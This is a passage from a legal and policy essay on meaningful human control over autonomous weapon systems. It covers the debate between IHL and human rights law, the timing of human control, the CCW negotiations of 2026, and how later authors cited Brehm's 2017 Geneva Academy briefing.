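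It is harder to say how far human rights law governs combat. Human Rights Watch accepts that in armed conflict the IHL rules on distinction and proportionality can determine whether a killing is "arbitrary", and therefore a violation of the right to life. If so, human rights law adds little to the rules on whom an army may attack. It would mainly add rules in areas such as privacy, discrimination and the right to a remedy. On this view, much of Brehm's analysis of sentry guns in peacetime would not apply to the same guns in battle, and she does not claim that it would.

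Lawyers usually give international humanitarian law (IHL) priority in combat under the principle of *lex specialis*, which favours the body of law more specifically tailored to a situation. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) suggest that human rights law might be the more specific body on human control, because the drafters of IHL did not anticipate machines that choose their own targets. They find some support for the requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law. Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020.

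A government that relies on existing law could reply that IHL already covers the matter because it regulates attacks by any weapon. The absence of a special rule for machines may mean only that the general rules apply. Shany and Shereshevsky write cautiously that human rights law "might be recognized" as having priority, and they describe meaningful human control as a new and potentially revolutionary requirement. Their argument therefore supports Brehm's call for an explicit rule better than it supports the idea that courts would already enforce one in combat.

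### Control before or during an attack

Schmitt and Thurnher hold that people can exercise their judgement before launch, for example by setting how much doubt or civilian harm the weapon will tolerate. Turkey likewise told the CCW group that control does not mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows that judgement to come before launch. Brehm, by contrast, wants control to continue, or at least recur often, during the attack.

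The case for control beforehand rests partly on military necessity. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. A rule requiring constant supervision would disable the weapon when it was needed most. Planning can also do much to limit the risk, because a weapon that operates for three minutes over empty water leaves little time for anything unexpected to happen. Brehm allows for cases like this when she accepts cruise missiles that nobody supervises in their last few seconds.

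Supporters of continuing control can use the same example to support their own case, since short operations are safe only because circumstances have no time to change. In a longer operation, the programmer's knowledge goes out of date, so a threshold chosen on Monday cannot take account of families who return to a village on Wednesday. If jamming cuts the link, the army can have the weapon stop attacking until someone restores it. This would sacrifice some military advantage, and the two sides' real disagreement is over that sacrifice.

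Shany and Shereshevsky add a moral reason that would hold even if AWS made no mistakes and followed the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may decide to let him live, whereas an AWS would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to refrain from killing as fundamental to human dignity and to humanity in warfare.

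An engineer might respond by programming the weapon never to fire at anyone lying still. That would preserve the engineer's mercy, but only in the cases the engineer foresaw. The argument from choice therefore favours human involvement close to when force is used. It has much less weight for weapons that destroy unmanned objects, because there is nobody to spare.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini concluded in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that no single level of human control suits every weapon. In their view, people must always be able to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, bear responsibility, and make the decisions that affect human life, but the control this requires varies with the weapon and the setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require the strictest levels, at which a person chooses the target.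 States could agree on exceptions, such as giving a person only a veto over systems that defend an area against incoming munitions.

This default is stricter than the more permissive version of Brehm's standard. It also removes some of the vagueness of "periodic" control, because users would follow the strict rule unless states had agreed on a looser one for that type of weapon. However, states would have to negotiate these exceptions, and they have not yet agreed that their talks are negotiations.

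### The talks in December 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, led the work through successive drafts known as the rolling text. By early September 2026 more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September.

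The report's definition, quoted by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is much wider than the one in the 2014 briefing. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Chair explained before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A sentry gun that can fire on its own would therefore count even if a guard could stop it. Sari warns that the wording may also cover parts of a wider network, such as sensors, merely because they can contribute to an attack.

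The Chair also explained that the phrase "specific group of targets" distinguishes a chosen formation from a general class, much as the Pentagon's directive does. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class therefore still meets the definition.

The rules in the draft that went into the final session were closer to existing law. According to the ICRC, they prohibited the use of AWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They did not prohibit AWS that target people. The Chair's draft of December 2025 had restricted AWS to targets that are military objectives by nature, but that limit was gone by July. The ICRC asked for a prohibition on AWS that target people and for the limit on targets so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

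The paragraph on human judgement and control was the closest to Brehm's proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the draft, it called for a responsible chain of command and for limits on time, area, type of target and number of engagements. It allowed only humans to change the weapon's targets or mission, and required that people be able to deactivate it. The summary did not list the continuous or frequent checks that Brehm proposed, so an army might meet the requirements largely through planning, provided that it kept a means of switching the weapon off.

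The version that the group finally adopted disappointed campaigners. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that it did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The text is closest to the existing-law position with added conditions, and so closer to the 2014 briefing than to the treaties that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch want. Its material on control brings it somewhat closer to Brehm's position, but it creates no legal obligation, and Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it set no new standard.

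The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what to do with this text. Bot Mutiny describes a proposal by an Irish-led group of 50 states for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and within about ninety minutes "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

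The states agreed to draw up a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can still stop the instrument from becoming binding. In 2017 Brehm thought the expert group was well placed to write a control requirement. The group has now drafted much of one, but states have not agreed to make it law.

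The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, so a majority of states there could start treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent. The treaty could also cover policing, which a CCW protocol would leave out. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and 152 states then voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2025, Asia Times reports, 156 voted for another that drew attention to the "serious challenges and concerns" the weapons raise. These resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty would bind only those that joined it, so the main military powers could stay outside.

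## Who cited the briefings and how they used them

Several authors writing about autonomous weapons between 2019 and 2021 cited Brehm's 2017 briefing. Most used it for a definition, for background or as an example of a legal position, but a master's student in Sweden used its legal analysis in detail. One of the citing authors had commented on Brehm's draft, and one of the citing papers is Brehm's own, so the citations are weaker evidence of a wide readership than their number suggests. They also predate the CCW group's rolling text, so they are little help in explaining how that text was written.

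### A background citation

*Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, explains why states find it hard to agree on a binding duty of human control in the CCW, and why they should anyway. One footnote refers to pages 15 and 16 of Brehm's study, in her chapter on how to picture an AWS. The footnotes just before it concern a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and delegations that want a shared definition. Those just after it cite the American directive and the ICRC's work on critical functions. The citation therefore probably supports a point about defining the weapons, which doesn't depend on Brehm's legal conclusions.

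Cambridge University Press publishes the journal on behalf of the ICRC, but a footnote in one article is not a sign that the ICRC accepted Brehm's conclusions.

### A Swedish study of human control

Musco Eklund (2020) made much fuller use of the briefing in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, citing Brehm in at least nine footnotes. She wrote this master's thesis at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which published it as a report for the Swedish Armed Forces. She compared how states and organisations define meaningful human control, and then asked what the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights would add.

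| Pages of the 2017 briefing | Point for which Musco Eklund cites them |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | It is hard to define an AWS |
| 8 | No rule of international law deals specifically with autonomy in weapons |
| 21 | Machines calculate and do not decide as people do |
| 26 | IHL and human rights law protect life differently |
| 43 | Technical description of the East German fence mines |
| 6 | People must be able to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decisions |
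| 48 | People must be personally engaged in every use of force |
| The study as a whole (two footnotes) | Human rights law also applies in armed conflict, and rights other than the right to life are relevant |

Pages 6 and 48 contain legal conclusions, and Musco Eklund handles them differently. She cites page 6 to support her own argument about investigations. When a state kills someone, the European Court requires an investigation that can establish whether the force was justified and who was responsible. Musco Eklund thinks this may be difficult if the weapon relied on machine learning, because such systems may not be transparent enough for investigators to judge whether their use was legal. Brehm's demand that people be able to explain an algorithm's decisions fits this argument well.

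Musco Eklund is more cautious about page 48, where Brehm considers constant personal engagement inherent in the right to life. Musco Eklund writes only that most of the Court's case law presupposes some possibility of human supervision and intervention, and that the Court has not yet said what it would require for autonomous weapons. She cites Brehm's view with "cf.", which lawyers use to invite comparison between two positions.

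The thesis also shows signs of influence outside its footnotes. Musco Eklund infers from the Court's judgment on the East German border that there must be control over the "individuated use" of a weapon. Brehm also uses the unusual word "individuated", and Musco Eklund cites her in the same passage for the description of the mines. The thesis also treats being able to determine which body of law governs a use of force as an element of meaningful human control. This matches a key message on page 6 of the briefing, a page that Musco Eklund cites. But Musco Eklund has her own reason, which is that IHL and human rights law permit different uses of force, and another lawyer could reach the same result from that premise without reading Brehm.

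Much of the thesis relies on the Court's own judgments. In *McCann and Others v the United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead suspected members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to carry out a bombing. The suspects were unarmed and there was no bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed in the danger, but found a violation in how the operation was planned and controlled. Musco Eklund infers that planning may matter even more for an AWS. If time passes between the launch and the shot, a state probably could not excuse a mistaken killing by citing what its operator believed at launch, unless someone was still supervising the weapon and understood its surroundings.

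Musco Eklund used Brehm's analysis but did not support Brehm's call for an explicit control requirement. Less than three years after the briefing, she concluded that meaningful human control was still not defined well enough to be the basis of any regulation. Her student thesis is the best evidence that the briefing helped another lawyer analyse the problem, although it does not set Swedish policy.

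### The report by SIPRI and the ICRC

Better-known institutions cited Brehm more briefly. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) described practical ways for people to control an AWS. It was written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, which had held an expert workshop on the subject in June 2019. Its legal analysis starts from three difficulties: the law calls for value judgements, whereas an AWS works from sensor data and programmed indicators; circumstances may change after someone activates the weapon; and users cannot fully foresee its effects.

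The workshop's experts disagreed about whether better engineering could remove these difficulties. Some thought it could, and Boulanin and colleagues cite Schmitt and Thurnher as an example. Others held that IHL requires people to make judgements however sophisticated the weapon becomes, and the only example Boulanin and colleagues cite for this view is Brehm's briefing. So by 2020, researchers at two prominent institutions considered the briefing a suitable reference for one side of a central dispute.

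They do not adopt her position, however. They observe that both groups of experts accept the same kinds of practical control: limits on the weapon's settings, control of its surroundings and human supervision. They leave open how far existing IHL requires these measures, and recommend that states clarify it.

Boulanin and colleagues answered one question that Brehm had left open, which is when an attack with an AWS begins. They chose the moment of activation, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anyone in its area who fits its target profile. For this they cite Robert Sparrow and William Boothby, who has written a book on the law of targeting.

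Boulanin and colleagues also conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. This resembles the 2014 briefing, but they do not cite it. They could have taken the idea from other sources, including Schmitt and Thurnher's desert example, which is in an article they do cite.

Their legal analysis covers only IHL. It therefore omits Brehm's work on policing, border control and the European Court, although this was the most distinctive part of her study.

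### Commenters and reviewers

The two groups of researchers knew each other's work before publication. Brehm thanks six people for comments on her draft: Neil Davison, Merel Ekelhof, Sandra Krähenmann, Richard Moyes, Michael Siegrist and Ozlem Ulgen. Davison later co-wrote the SIPRI–ICRC report. According to its biographical note, he had by then represented the ICRC on weapons issues for nine years, so he already worked there when he commented on Brehm's draft. Moyes wrote a paper on the key elements of meaningful human control for the organisation Article 36, which published it in 2016.

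Boulanin and colleagues list Ekelhof, Moyes and Siegrist among the participants in the 2019 workshop, so four of Brehm's six commenters took part in the SIPRI–ICRC project. Brehm was one of the report's five peer reviewers. The Swiss foreign ministry, which had paid for both briefings, helped fund the project, as did the Dutch and Swedish foreign ministries.

These contacts make it likely that people at the ICRC knew Brehm's arguments well, but they do not show who influenced whom. Davison may have taken ideas from the draft, or his comments may have changed it. He also published his own analysis of autonomous weapons under IHL in November 2017, six months after the briefing appeared. Researchers who had discussed the same questions for years could easily reach similar answers together, and their footnotes would not show how they did so.

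### The Swiss side event

Switzerland also helped bring the 2017 briefing to governments' attention. On 13 November 2017, according to the Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) page, the Academy and the Swiss foreign ministry held a lunchtime event at the meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. Nikolas Stürchler, who headed the ministry's section for humanitarian law and international criminal justice, moderated it. Brehm and Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School spoke about the legal limits on AWS, and the organisers based the discussion on her briefing and Harvard's study "War-Algorithm Accountability".

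The event is the clearest evidence that delegates could have heard Brehm's conclusions, but much weaker evidence that they used them. The panel covered two studies, so a delegate who later spoke about responsibility for algorithms might have taken the point from Lewis, Brehm or neither.

Switzerland had also begun to set out its policy before Brehm's study. She cites its April 2015 statement to the CCW and the "compliance-based" working paper it submitted in March 2016. She uses the statement to show that the parties agreed any use of force must comply with international law, so the documented borrowing on this point is hers from Switzerland. Switzerland submitted a further paper on the same approach on 10 November 2017, three days before the side event. The Swiss drafters could have read the briefing by then, but the event came too late to influence their text.

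Some Swiss politicians had also taken up the issue before the briefing was published. At its launch, according to the Geneva Academy, Brehm mentioned two motions in the Swiss parliament that called for an international prohibition of fully autonomous weapons.

### Brehm's work for Article 36

By the time of the side event, Brehm was an adviser to Article 36 as well as a researcher at the Academy. Two years later she wrote *Targeting people*, a policy note that Article 36 published for the CCW meeting of November 2019. She cites page 67 of her own briefing for the argument that it is arguably illegal to use force in a way that makes it impossible to investigate afterwards whether a killing was justified. She does not cite the 2014 briefing. She was carrying an argument from her academic work into advocacy, but because she was citing herself, the citation is not evidence of what others thought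 of her briefing.

Her position had also become stricter. In 2017 she had accepted some categorical targeting of enemy combatants. She now argued for a ban on targeting people with AWS, and warned that a ban would not be enough by itself, because many of her objections also applied to weapons aimed at objects.

One reason for her concern was that safety measures can shift the burden of proof. If an army clears everyone out of an area before it switches on an AWS, anyone who then enters may have to show that they are not a target. The kind of exclusion that Brehm had derived from the *Paşa* case in 2017 can therefore put people at risk. An army might also give medics a marker that sensors can read. IHL protects medics even if they wear no emblem, but a medic without the marker might in practice have to prove a right to protection.

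On the prohibition, the documented influence is again that of the ICRC on Brehm. Her Article 36 note quotes an ICRC statement of April 2018 suggesting that ethical concerns might rule out weapons of this kind. The ICRC's 2021 recommendation to ban AWS that target people therefore continued a view it had voiced before Brehm's note appeared.

Others soon cited the note. Boulanin and colleagues refer to it when they discuss the objection that an AWS reduces human beings to data points. *Stepping back from the brink* cites it in a footnote with several other works, including the SIPRI–ICRC report. These references are evidence of Brehm's standing in the debate, but not of the 2017 briefing's. Before writing either text, she had also given CCW delegates a presentation on meaningful human control at their informal meeting in April 2015.

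### Earlier human rights arguments

Human rights lawyers had raised many of the same concerns before the Academy published anything on autonomous weapons, and Brehm acknowledges several of them. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to consider how to make robotic technologies comply better with human rights and humanitarian law. His successor, Christof Heyns, warned in 2013 that programmers would struggle to turn value judgements into algorithms, and that removing human deliberation from life-and-death decisions could be incompatible with human dignity.

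Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic followed in May 2014 with *Shaking the Foundations*, a report on the human rights implications of "killer robots", six months before the first briefing and three years before the second. Amnesty International published a paper on five human rights issues in 2015, and Heyns wrote an article on police use of AWS in 2016. Brehm cites these three works right after noting that the subject had received comparatively little attention, so she was extending an existing line of argument.

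Human Rights Watch was already treating autonomous weapons as a human rights problem in May 2014, so it cannot have learned to do so from the Academy. Its 2025 call for a treaty that covers policing as well as war follows naturally from its own earlier work. It may still have used the briefings for particular points, but its general approach is not evidence that it did.

Heyns, a better-known advocate than Brehm, also made the argument from dignity. In April 2016 he told CCW delegates that people targeted by autonomous weapons "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Boulanin and colleagues quote this passage in their chapter on ethics, and Brehm quotes it in her note for Article 36. Later writers who object that autonomous weapons treat people as data are at least as likely to have taken the objection from Heyns as from the 2017 briefing.

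Similar conclusions also don't prove that the UN's human rights bodies relied on the briefings. The Human Rights Committee's conditional advice in General Comment No. 36 resembles the 2014 briefing, but Heyns had already given the Human Rights Council a similar view in 2013. According to Brehm, he argued that states should prohibit AWS to the extent that the weapons cannot comply with IHL. The Committee could have based its position on his report, its own understanding of the right to life, or the Academy's work. The Council's Advisory Committee, which reported in 2025, could draw on all these sources and a further decade of debate.

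More specific similarities would be better evidence of influence. For example, a document might test autonomous weapons against the European Court's judgments on border mines and the Cypriot buffer zone, and reach Brehm's conclusions about individuated force. Musco Eklund cites Brehm when she discusses these judgments, so the case for influence is stronger for her thesis than for the more prominent documents that only share the Academy's concerns.
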